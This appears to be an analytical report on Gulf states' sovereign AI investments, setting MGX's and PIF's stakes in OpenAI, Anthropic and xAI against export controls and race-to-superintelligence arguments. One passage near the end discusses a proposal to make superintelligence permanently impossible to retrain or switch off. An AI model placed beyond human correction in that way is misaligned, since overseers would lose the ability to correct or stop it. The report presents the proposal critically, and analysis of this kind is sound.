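# Gulf Sovereign AI Investment as a Bet on Access Rather than Dominance

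## The Gulf investors and what they might be buying

Gulf sovereign AI investment is spending on artificial intelligence by funds and companies that act for the states, or the ruling families, of the Arab monarchies on the Persian Gulf. The two most prominent programmes belong to Saudi Arabia and to Abu Dhabi, the wealthiest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Between them, they have bought shares in leading American AI companies, begun building very large data centres and funded their own language models.

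Neither country has produced a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Those come mostly from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with Chinese developers as the main competition, and the advanced chips come overwhelmingly from Nvidia, also an American company. The two governments are therefore spending heavily in a field where others make the best products. They might think AI will give someone enormous power and want a stake in whoever gets it. They might equally want financial returns, an industry to support their economies after oil, or another reason for Washington to defend them.

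### Abu Dhabi: G42 and MGX

G42 is the older of Abu Dhabi's two main AI institutions. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the emirate's ruler, formed it in 2018, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute. The company develops language models, builds AI applications and invests in data centres. Its cloud division, Core42, rents out computing power. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own minority stakes.

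In Alexander's account, AI had come to need more capital than a company like G42 could provide, so G42 joined Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, to found the investment firm MGX in 2024 with a target portfolio of $100 billion. The Edge Malaysia reported at the time, citing unnamed sources, that the first money was new capital from Abu Dhabi's government. By July 2026 MGX had raised $49 billion for its first fund from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, and it already held shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

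Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX, is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. Since January 2024 he has chaired the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which sets Abu Dhabi's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Two months after the council was created, it announced the founding of MGX, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*.

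At least four people below Tahnoon bin Zayed also attended board meetings of both MGX and G42. They are Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala; Jassem Al Zaabi, whom Silver Lake has listed as chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance; Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42; and Martin Edelman. WAM, the state news agency, lists all four at MGX's October 2026 meeting in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026). The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists them at G42's meeting at the end of 2025, along with Brad Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban of Silver Lake.

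G42's break with its Chinese suppliers illustrates the consequences of this. American officials worried that the company was too close to the Chinese government, and G42 said it would cut ties with Chinese hardware makers. "We cannot work with both sides," Peng Xiao said in December 2023, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024). Because G42's chairman was also the official responsible for the UAE's security, the change was more than a purchasing decision. It put the country's main AI company on the American side of the dispute between the United States and China.

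Not every deal is necessarily an act of state. MGX now manages other people's money, and its directors sometimes talk like fund managers. At the October meeting, WAM reported, they discussed selling some holdings so that investors could have cash early. The Abu Dhabi Media Office calls MGX "a UAE national company", while The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, calls it a private investment firm. Motives are hard to work out because buying OpenAI shares makes sense both as a bet on OpenAI's profits and as a way to please the American government, and the same man is in charge of pursuing both aims.

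### Saudi Arabia: PIF and Humain

Saudi Arabia invests through the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund that dates from 1971. Crown Prince and Prime Minister Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, and Yasir Al-Rumayyan runs it as governor. Under the *Public Investment Fund Law*, the fund is financially and administratively independent but reports to the Council of Economic and Development Affairs, a government body.

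Humain is PIF's AI company. The crown prince announced it on 12 May 2025 and became its chairman. Its remit covers data centres, cloud services, AI models and applications, and it took over ALLaM, an Arabic language model, from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority. PIF owns 51 per cent, and the state oil company Aramco has held the other 49 per cent since November 2026, as Arab News reported.

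HUMAIN launched the same week that President Trump visited Saudi Arabia. FTI Consulting, which distributes material for PIF in the United States and files copies with the Justice Department, sent out PIF's press release, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), with a covering note about the visit. The note may have mentioned the visit only to attract press attention. The release's stated aims are to diversify the Saudi economy and make the country a "globally competitive" AI hub.

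The crown prince's chairmanship is weak evidence that he considers AI especially important, because the fund he chairs also pays for a Six Flags theme park, an airline and a professional golf tour. PIF's plan for 2026 to 2030 has six priority areas: tourism and entertainment, advanced manufacturing, urban districts, logistics, clean energy and water, and the new city of Neom (PIF, 2026). AI is not one of them, though Yazeed Al-Humied, a deputy governor of the fund, told Arab News that it enables all six. A government convinced that AI would soon decide the balance of world power would probably have ranked it higher, but a fund's published strategy is an unlikely place to state such a conviction.

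### Chips, data centres and American permission

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. The industry often measures it by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW), because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. Alexander estimates that one gigawatt costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more. He cites a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that put American AI compute at about 15 GW at the start of 2026, about three-quarters of the world's total. At the end of 2024 the Gulf had about 1 GW of data centres of all kinds, including those under construction, and most of that capacity was for ordinary cloud computing.

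Closing such a gap takes money, which the Gulf has, and chips, which it can get only with American consent. The most advanced AI chips are controlled goods, so exporting them requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but American rules still apply because the chips depend on American technology. G42 and Core42 are currently exempt from licensing, but the exemption lapses in April 2027 unless the Commerce Department renews it or the two become US companies. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that this last requirement had baffled export control specialists.

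### Control, shares and supply

Discussion of Gulf ambitions tends to run together three different things that money might buy.

Dominance means controlling the leading AI systems, and it is hard to see how either state could buy that. Four American companies (Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) planned early in 2026 to spend about $650 billion on capital projects that year, according to Alexander, while capital outflows from all six Gulf monarchies came to $313 billion in 2024. Gulf sovereign funds hold more than $5 trillion in assets, so a determined ruler could match the American companies' spending for a while by selling assets. He would still need researchers, chips and a licence for the chips.

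An ownership share, or equity, entitles the holder to part of a company's profits and perhaps to a vote, but a small shareholder does not control the company and has no automatic right to its products. Access means being able to obtain and use advanced chips and models that others control.

Suppose a retired teacher owns a tenth of a small-town bakery. One week flour is short, and the baker sells every loaf to a hotel that has a standing order, leaving the teacher without bread. She has no complaint as a shareholder, since a tenth of the profit is hers. The hotel gets bread each morning but owns no part of the bakery, and it would go without if the baker cancelled its order. Export licensing is like a town official who can forbid the baker to deliver to certain addresses, even if the customer there owns shares or has a standing order.

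Abu Dhabi's own dealings include both positions. In France, MGX is developing a group of data centres of up to 3 GW with Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, and Mistral, a French AI developer. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that Mistral gets priority access to the computing power, so MGX is helping to pay for capacity that another company can use first. At home, Abu Dhabi's government and its oil company ADNOC signed agreements in November 2026 to use OpenAI's models on chips inside the UAE, just after the crown prince of Abu Dhabi met OpenAI's chief executive, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*. These are customer agreements that a government with no OpenAI shares could also sign.

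In practice, owning shares may help an investor as a customer. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars will listen to the people who supply them, and MGX's investments in OpenAI probably help Abu Dhabi's ministries when they buy from it. But Abu Dhabi cannot enforce this kind of goodwill, and OpenAI cannot waive an American licensing rule for a favoured shareholder. Ownership can even hinder access. If Washington holds G42 to the condition in its exemption, Emirati leaders may have to choose, as EnterpriseAM puts it, between keeping control of the company and keeping its supply of chips.

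### Races and decisive advantages

A race model is a formal or strategic model in which several actors compete to develop advanced AI first and the leader gains most. In a simple version, each contestant decides how much to spend, and spending more improves its chance of finishing first. If the prize is worth *V*, a contestant with a chance *p* of winning and costs *c* expects a net gain of *pV* − *c*. A close second earns nothing, so such models often predict that contestants who are slightly behind will cut testing and other precautions to catch up. The contestants are usually companies, or the United States and China. Alexander calls the comparison with the Cold War space race common but too narrow because it leaves out countries that supply capital, electricity and sites.

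A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state. Few leads in history qualify. Even while the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe. The argument that AI could produce such a lead usually starts from AI systems that speed up AI research. Alexander notes that AI agents have begun to match human programmers and that this helps the models improve faster. If the effect is strong enough, a developer a few months ahead could pull further away each month until nobody could catch it. It may not be, since rivals can copy or steal methods, and a faster researcher still has to wait for chips and power stations. The decisive prize is what the winner would gain if the argument is right. If it is wrong, AI may be more like aircraft manufacturing, where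 the leader does well and the runner-up also makes money.

The Gulf states' public statements suggest economic motives for their AI spending, rather than a belief that someone else will win a decisive prize. In October 2026, Peng Xiao told an audience in Dubai that the UAE could sell intelligence abroad in place of energy (Abigael, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, 2026). PIF cites diversification. Security is the other obvious motive, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has made it more pressing. Iran retaliated against American-operated data centres in the Gulf, among many other targets, and EnterpriseAM discusses the dispute over G42's chips alongside American security commitments and the future of US bases in the UAE.

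Public statements are weak evidence of motive here. A ruler who privately expected an American company to gain power over every other state would have good reasons to keep quiet about it and call his purchases investments. It would be harder to disguise what he bought and on what terms. An oil exporter seeking a new industry needs data centres at home with paying tenants, whereas a state preparing for someone else to win needs a claim that the winner will still honour once it no longer needs the state's money.

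## Why a state that cannot win a race might pay for a share

A rich state that is unlikely to build the best AI itself has four broad options. It can try anyway. It can buy shares in the companies that might succeed. It can secure a supply of their models and chips, often by hosting their data centres. Or it can stay out and buy AI on the open market as needed. The Gulf states mix these options.

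### What each option costs

Racing is by far the most expensive option. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that building a frontier developer from scratch outside the United States and China would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half of that would go on about three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them. Staff would cost another $65 billion, and payments to stop voters and host regions from turning against the project about $80 billion. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says his figures for chips and data centres may be accurate only to an order of magnitude. In a later interview with Reed (2026), he said he expected the total cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

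Leicht had a coalition of democracies in mind because he thinks no single government could pay for the project. Gulf sovereign funds could, but the Gulf states would be more exposed to the American pressure he worries about. The project would need Nvidia's chips and, at the start, American coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision), and Washington could withhold both. Leicht's coalition could respond by threatening to withhold European chip-making machines, but Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have no comparable leverage.

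The United States also has a very large lead in computing power. In October 2025, it had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined, according to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025).

A cheaper attempt might not be worth much. Leicht considers a "fast-follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders. A government would do better to import the best models for as long as the US allows their sale. If the US withholds them and they matter as much as he fears, second-best models will not make up for the loss. He concedes that a follower has uses, such as handling data too sensitive to send abroad.

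Buying shares costs far less and requires no chips, but a Gulf state has the most to offer as a host for data centres. Using a financial model of data centres, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW site in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value. Energy prices and tax breaks mattered less. If a Gulf monarchy can approve a site and connect it to power quickly, that speed may therefore be worth more to developers than its cheap gas.

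A state might stay out because most of the benefit of AI may come from using it well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers, meaning states with real influence that cannot match the United States or China in AI, can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This strategy depends on someone being willing to sell them access. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic complied by turning both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that users in allied countries lost access without warning and had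 no remedy under their contracts.

Access began returning on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a foreign government that owned shares in Anthropic would still have lost access for all of it.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why a share can still look attractive. Suppose the winner of the race gains a prize worth $10 trillion, and a state that races spends $500 billion for a 1 per cent chance of winning. That chance is worth $100 billion, so the state loses $400 billion on average. It would need a 5 per cent chance to break even.

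Now suppose that the state spends $20 billion in total on a 1 per cent stake in each of several companies, and that there is an 80 per cent chance that one of them wins. One per cent of the prize is $100 billion, so the stakes have an expected value of $80 billion if the winner is certain to honour the state's claim. If the probability that it does so is *h*, the expected value is 80*h* billion dollars, and the investment is profitable on average only when *h* is greater than 25 per cent.

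In general, if a state pays *c* for a fraction *s* of companies with a joint chance *p* of winning a prize *V*, it gains on average when

*s* × *p* × *h* × *V* > *c*

Buying stakes in several companies makes it less likely that the state ends up with nothing, but it does not improve the average return here. Suppose one of the companies has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and 1 per cent of it costs $5 billion. That stake is worth 20*h* billion dollars, so *h* must again exceed 25 per cent for the stake to be worth more than its price.

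The example ignores dilution. AI companies keep selling new shares to pay for chips, and if that cut the state's stake to half a per cent, the winner would have to be at least 50 per cent likely to pay out. But the shares may be worth something even if nobody wins a decisive prize, and the state can sell them early. The example also treats the racers' chances as fixed, although outside money may change how they compete.

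### The enforceability paradox

The least certain number in the example is *h*. A shareholder in an ordinary company can sue, and the company also has a reason to pay because it may want to raise money again. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage no longer needs investors, and no foreign court can force it to pay. If the winner's own government takes the company over, the foreign shareholder depends on that government to honor the claim.

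*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a state with such an advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". In political science, anarchy means a world with no authority above states. In a hierarchy, the state at the top decides which of its debts to pay.

So the more decisive the prize, the harder it is to force the winner to share it. Suppose that a winner would honour the claim with 80 per cent probability if the prize were $5,000 billion, 50 per cent if it were $10,000 billion, and 5 per cent if it were $50,000 billion. The $20 billion stake would then be worth $32 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion respectively, so past a certain point a bigger prize would reduce the value of the share.

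If the prize is worth $50 trillion, the 1 per cent chance that racing offers is worth $500 billion, exactly what racing costs. For a larger prize, racing could be a better purchase than a share, even for a state that will almost certainly lose. A state that wins also does not need anyone to keep a promise. Leicht reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. He thinks that if frontier AI is decisive and America is unreliable, the only sure protection is a frontier model of one's own.

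A winner might pay anyway. American founders and pension funds own the same kind of shares, so a government that cancelled them all would take wealth from its own citizens, though it could cancel just the foreign-owned shares. Paying out 1 per cent would also cost little to a winner that had gained almost everything, but it could refuse just as easily.

Timing helps the shareholder more, because a decisive lead may take years to build and the owner could sell the shares at a higher price in the meantime. That requires a willing buyer. If investors came to expect that the winner would stop paying shareholders, the share price would fall long before the payments stopped.

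### The Vassal's Wager

A state can also bet on a government rather than a company. AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) calls this the "Vassal's Wager," in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes its ally wins.

The argument starts from a scenario in which no international agreement stops dangerous AI development and AI systems come to do most AI research. The superpowers then race for a decisive advantage, and middle powers can neither keep up nor stop them. Countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands could delay an AI programme by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but AI Scenarios predicts that superpowers would build domestic replacements within a handful of years.

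The wager pays off only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its own AI and avoids a war with rivals, who may attack once they see that they are losing. The patron must also respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing obliges it to. Suppose, as before, that the state has an 80 per cent chance of backing the winner. If the winner is 80 per cent likely to keep control, 80 per cent likely to avoid war and 50 per cent likely to keep its word, a claim on the winner has a 32 per cent chance of being honoured, and the $20 billion stake is worth $25.6 billion. If the chance that the winner keeps its word drops to 35 per cent, the 32 per cent falls to about 22 per cent and the stake loses money on average.

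The wager risks a state's independence as well as $20 billion, since a vassal would have no recourse if its patron took that independence away. But a neutral country would be just as helpless. If every option leaves a small state at the winner's mercy, even a slightly better chance of good treatment could be worth a lot to its rulers. The wager is less foolish than its name suggests if friendship before the victory affects treatment afterwards, though AI Scenarios does not guarantee that it would.

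This argument depends on AI research speeding up enough for the leader to leave everyone else behind. If progress levels off first, a Gulf state that has sided with the United States will have made a fairly ordinary alliance that includes some expensive data centres.

### Bargaining for access

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson proposes that middle powers get something in return while they are still useful. He assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and advises against competing with them directly.

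The main aim is guaranteed access to frontier models. A government can offer to host a company's data centres in return for access, which would also give the company more bargaining power against Washington. It can use the company's models so widely that cutting off its access would be expensive. Once AI companies have listed on the stock market, it can invest billions in them and ask for an access guarantee in return.

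Forethought's plan also requires a credible alternative supplier, and China is the only candidate. Under the plan, middle powers should be prepared to send their chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refuses them access. Davidson was thinking mainly of Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, several of which matter to the chip industry. A Gulf monarchy would have to threaten to withdraw capital or sites instead. G42's promise to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers has already weakened the UAE's position.

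Chinese models may still be a partial fallback. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 assessment of one of them, Kimi K3, by the British and American governments. Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in to a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, which are not available for download, succeeded in six or seven. The gap was wide, at least for hacking, but a state that lost access to American models could still use an open-weight Chinese one if it had the chips to run it, most of which are American.

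Davidson has two proposals for the stage when the United States might stop needing its allies. In the first, allies get a "kill switch", a way to destroy American data centres if Washington withdraws access. In the second, developers build superintelligence so that it refuses to crush other countries. Davidson himself raises the main objection to the second proposal. To make that refusal binding, the United States would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently, so that no later government could retrain the system or switch it off. Few governments would agree to this, and outsiders would struggle to check that it had been done.

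Others are more hopeful about ordinary bargaining. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the UAE as its example of alignment "from a position of strength". It says Abu Dhabi used its capital, energy and location to win access to advanced models and a large data-centre project, becoming "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that enough choice and bargaining power can keep dependence from becoming subordination. Chatham House nevertheless calls alignment a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to supply its partners. It advises those partners to get the terms in writing, including when either side may suspend the arrangement.

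The order of June 2026 shows a weakness in this advice. Leicht argues that the administration was trying to solve a domestic cybersecurity problem and gave no serious thought to its allies. Bargaining power can discourage a government from deliberately threatening a partner, but it is less useful when officials act in a hurry and don't consider the partner at all.

Bargaining also works only while the stronger side wants something. American companies currently want money and sites with electricity, so the Gulf states can ask for favours in return. A winner with a decisive advantage might want neither. Chatham House's argument is therefore most persuasive for the years before such a victory, or for a world where nobody wins one.

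### What a purchase reveals about the buyer

One cannot infer from a large purchase of AI shares that the buyer expects a decisive prize, because the price reflects only the product of three things: the size of the prize, the chance of winning it and the chance of being paid. In the worked example, 1 per cent of the companies costs $20 billion, which values them at $2,000 billion altogether. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, that is a fair price for a $2,500 billion prize that the winner is certain to share, and also for a $10,000 billion prize that the winner has only a 25 per cent chance of sharing.

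An investor who buys shares at the market price may not have thought about how the AI race will end. A dentist whose pension fund holds technology shares, for example, has probably never considered whether AI will make one country dominant. A sovereign fund that pays the same price as other investors may likewise have no beliefs about AI that differ from theirs.

The size of the purchase is a little more informative, because a fund that puts half its assets into AI is more confident than one that puts in a twentieth. But that confidence may only be in ordinary profits. Better evidence of motive comes from choices that would make sense under one explanation and look odd under another.

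### Four explanations

The first explanation is that Gulf rulers expect somebody to gain overwhelming power from AI, believe they cannot do so themselves, and are paying for a stake in the winner or for its goodwill.

The second is a large but enforceable commercial prize, in which AI companies make enormous profits, several of them survive, and the courts still protect shareholders. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) draws a similar distinction, arguing that a middle power needs a patron if AI is like a weapon, and enough revenue to buy some if it is like oil. Even the commercial prize may disappoint. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that Anthropic told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue in one quarter, more than double the quarter before, but argues that competition could squeeze margins and that companies have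 to keep putting their profits into training the next model.

The third explanation is diversification from oil. On this account, the governments want industries and exports at home, and value foreign shares mainly for the income or partnerships they bring. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* lists the Gulf states among the countries hoping to gain an advantage in one part of the industry, such as data centres or energy, and casts doubt on whether such hopes are realistic.

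The fourth reason is American protection. A government may spend on AI for the same reason it might buy American fighter jets, to give Washington a stake in its survival. In a single announcement in July 2026, the Commerce Department eased exports of Nvidia chips and military equipment to the UAE (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) adds that the department cited the two countries' military partnership, and that its approval of chips for the UAE depended on matching Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure. Chips, arms and investment are evidently linked, but this doesn't show which of them Abu Dhabi wants most.

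### Six tests

The table lists what each explanation predicts if it is the main motive. The predictions are rough because a government can have several motives at once.

| Test | Decisive prize | Enforceable commercial prize | Diversification from oil | American protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it accept worse than market terms? | Yes, in return for access or a promise from a likely winner | No | Yes for projects at home, no for foreign shares | Yes, if Washington notices the favour |
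| Does it spread money across rivals? | Yes, across all plausible winners, Chinese ones included if possible | Yes, where prices look good | Only if the rivals will build locally | Yes, but among American companies |
| Is it ready to sell? | No, while it trusts the winner to pay | Yes, at a good price | Yes for foreign shares, less so for local industry | Only if a sale would not offend Washington |
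| Does it keep another supplier? | Yes, unless its patron forbids it | Yes, if that saves money | Yes, to keep local projects running | No, if Washington objects |
| Does it attempt a frontier model? | Only if it distrusts every likely winner | Only if it expects a profit | Unlikely; smaller models for local use are enough | No, if Washington would see a rival |
| Does it choose control or access when they conflict? | Access | Whichever is worth more | Access, if the work stays in the country | Access, on Washington's terms |

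The first test is hard to apply because most shares in AI companies have not traded on a public exchange. The best comparison is with what other investors paid in the same funding round, but a state can pay the same share price and still overpay by also offering cheap electricity or promising to build something in the United States.

Spreading money across rivals is weak evidence by itself, since almost every investor does it. Investment in Chinese companies is a more useful test, because a ruler who cared only about backing the winner would want to own some of those too, unless he was sure the Americans would win or feared annoying them.

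Sales can also mislead. An investor who expects a decisive prize but doubts that the winner will share it should sell before the race ends, just as one seeking only profit might. A fund that manages clients' money may also sell because those clients want cash.

The tests on suppliers and frontier models separate a wish for independence from a wish for American favour. A government that kept a Chinese supplier despite American objections would be risking American favour for the sake of independence. An Arabic model that helps ministries answer letters is little evidence that a government is trying to compete at the frontier. A serious attempt to do so would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, if Leicht is roughly right, and would suggest that the government did not trust shares or allies to provide access to AI.

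When control of its national AI company conflicts with access to American chips, a government has to give something up. Surrendering control to keep the chips would fit a belief in a decisive prize and a desire for protection. It would also fit diversification, because a data centre is worth little without chips. Keeping control and losing the chips would be harder to explain by any of these three motives. It would suggest that the government wanted its own company more than the best technology, even if the company fell behind.

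## MGX's stakes in rival American AI companies

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which compete to build the best American models. xAI merged with SpaceX early in 2026, so MGX now has a stake in the combined company. These holdings gave the UAE more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Qatar's sovereign fund had invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's Humain in xAI.

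### The investments round by round

A young company usually raises money in rounds, selling new shares to a group of investors at one price. Lead investors negotiate the terms, and co-leads typically commit more than the rest of the group. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. In the table, a dash marks a figure missing from the announcements.

| Company | Date | Transaction | Total raised | Valuation | MGX's role |
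|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | Funding round | – | $300bn | Investor |
| OpenAI | By February 2026 | Employees' share sale | – | – | Buyer |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | Funding round | $122bn | $852bn | One of six co-leads |
| xAI | January 2026 | Series E | $20bn | – | Investor |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | IPO | $85.7bn | about $1,770bn | Shareholder after the xAI merger |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Series G | $30bn | $380bn | One of five co-leads, below two leads |
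| Anthropic | May 2026 | Series H | $65bn | $965bn | Investor, not a co-lead |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | IPO | $81.3bn | about $1,500bn | Buyer |

The totals combine all investors' contributions. MGX has mostly kept its own contributions private, but the other investors' commitments put an upper limit on its share of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced that individuals put in another $3 billion or more. That leaves at most $9 billion for MGX, Microsoft and more than 20 other institutions. MGX co-led the round, the largest in OpenAI's history, but may have contributed only $1 billion or $2 billion.

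The March round was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, according to WAM (2026). Repeated buying does not necessarily mean growing conviction. An investor that owned 1 per cent of OpenAI before the round would have had to spend $1.22 billion to keep its stake from shrinking to about 0.86 per cent.

In one of those earlier purchases, MGX bought shares from OpenAI's employees, as WAM (2026) reported after MGX's February board meeting. The money from such a sale goes to the employees rather than the company. An investor who mainly wanted OpenAI's gratitude would do better to fund a data centre, although a company benefits a little when its staff can sell shares without leaving.

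MGX's other AI investments are spread across the industry. It co-led a $1 billion round for Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed preside reunião do conselho da MGX* (2025). It later joined a $5 billion round that valued Databricks at $190 billion. MGX has also invested twice in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, the second time in a $5 billion round two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

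MGX invests in data centres through the AI Infrastructure Partnership, whose other backers include BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. The partnership was one of the buyers of Aligned Data Centers, which sold for about $40 billion, and Gulf News reports that the buyers have since committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX expected its portfolio companies to have contracts for more than 8 GW of capacity by the end of 2026. These investments depend less on which AI developer succeeds, because a data centre's owner can collect rent from whichever one is doing well.

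### Whose money is in Fund I

MGX's $49 billion first fund beat its target of $45 billion and had invested in 14 companies by the time it closed, The National reported. MGX did not say how much of the money came from Abu Dhabi and how much from outside investors.

NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* describes this outside money as the main difference between MGX and the older Gulf sovereign funds, which mostly invest government money. MGX plans to spend about $10 billion a year to reach its $100 billion target.

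Money from outside investors makes MGX's purchases weaker evidence of what Emirati leaders believe. If MGX put $1 billion into Anthropic from a fund in which outsiders had supplied 60 per cent of the money, Abu Dhabi would have risked only $400 million. The outsiders presumably want a return and have no interest in the UAE's standing in Washington.

Those clients also make it harder for MGX to overpay as a diplomatic favour. If it did so often, their returns would suffer and they might not invest in a second fund. But a state that wants influence has a good reason to manage other people's money, because it can get credit for the whole investment. Anthropic would see MGX as the source of the full $1 billion, so Sheikh Tahnoon could earn the goodwill due to a $1 billion investor even though only $400 million of the money was Emirati.

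MGX also invests alongside its founding partners, so some of its shares may be outside the fund.

### How much of the companies MGX owns

At Anthropic's Series H valuation of $965 billion, $1 billion bought about 0.1 per cent of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth $1,817 billion at their spring 2026 valuations, so all $49 billion of Fund I would have bought only 2.7 per cent of the two companies combined.

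The best evidence on MGX's holdings came when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. An MGX spokesperson said its stake had gained roughly $20 billion by the close that day, at $97.17 a share, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). Because MGX also paid something for the stake, its total value must exceed the gain, so MGX owns at least about 206 million shares ($20 billion divided by $97.17).

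At the offer price of $83, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted. The diluted figure also counts shares that the company may have to issue later, for example to staff with share options. At the closing price, the two values rise to about $1.29 trillion and $1.76 trillion. MGX's stake is then at least 1.6 per cent of the existing shares, or 1.1 per cent fully diluted.

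Anthropic filed its prospectus, called an S-1, with American regulators on 26 October. A company has to name outside shareholders who own 5 per cent or more, and EnterpriseAM found no Gulf investor in the filing, so MGX's stake was below 5 per cent at the time. The only large outside shareholders named are Amazon and Alphabet, which would own about 14.7 and 13.7 per cent after the IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

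Abu Dhabi's total holding in Anthropic is larger than MGX's. EnterpriseAM also lists investment vehicles linked to Mubadala and to the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC among the company's backers, and The National adds the Abu Dhabi Investment Council.

The $20 billion gain also shows that MGX either invested billions of dollars or bought some of its shares very cheaply. Shortly before Series G, ServerNews' *MGX из ОАЭ готова вложить сотни миллионов долларов в Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, reported that MGX was considering an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. By the close on 19 November, Anthropic was worth about 4.6 times its Series G valuation of $380 billion. Even $900 million invested in that round would have gained at most $3.3 billion, and less after dilution. To gain $20 billion from Series G alone, MGX would have needed to invest at least $5.5 billion. MGX already owned some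 Anthropic shares before the round, and those may account for much of the profit.

The profit is still unrealised. Anthropic's shares fell roughly 8.5 per cent the next day, which would have taken at least $1.7 billion off the value of MGX's stake.

These sums are large for an investment firm but modest for the Gulf. All of Fund I, including outsiders' money, equals about 1 per cent of Gulf sovereign funds' assets. A ruler who expected the winner of the AI race to dominate the world might want to invest far more, but might not be able to, because OpenAI's largest round had less than $9 billion left after the biggest backers and individual investors took their shares.

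### What the shares entitle MGX to

MGX cannot control Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but outside shareholders cannot.

Each co-founder also owns roughly 240 million ordinary shares, which carry 1.6 per cent of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If MGX's shares are of the same class, its 206 million or more would carry about 1.4 per cent, which is not enough to win a vote that the founders oppose.

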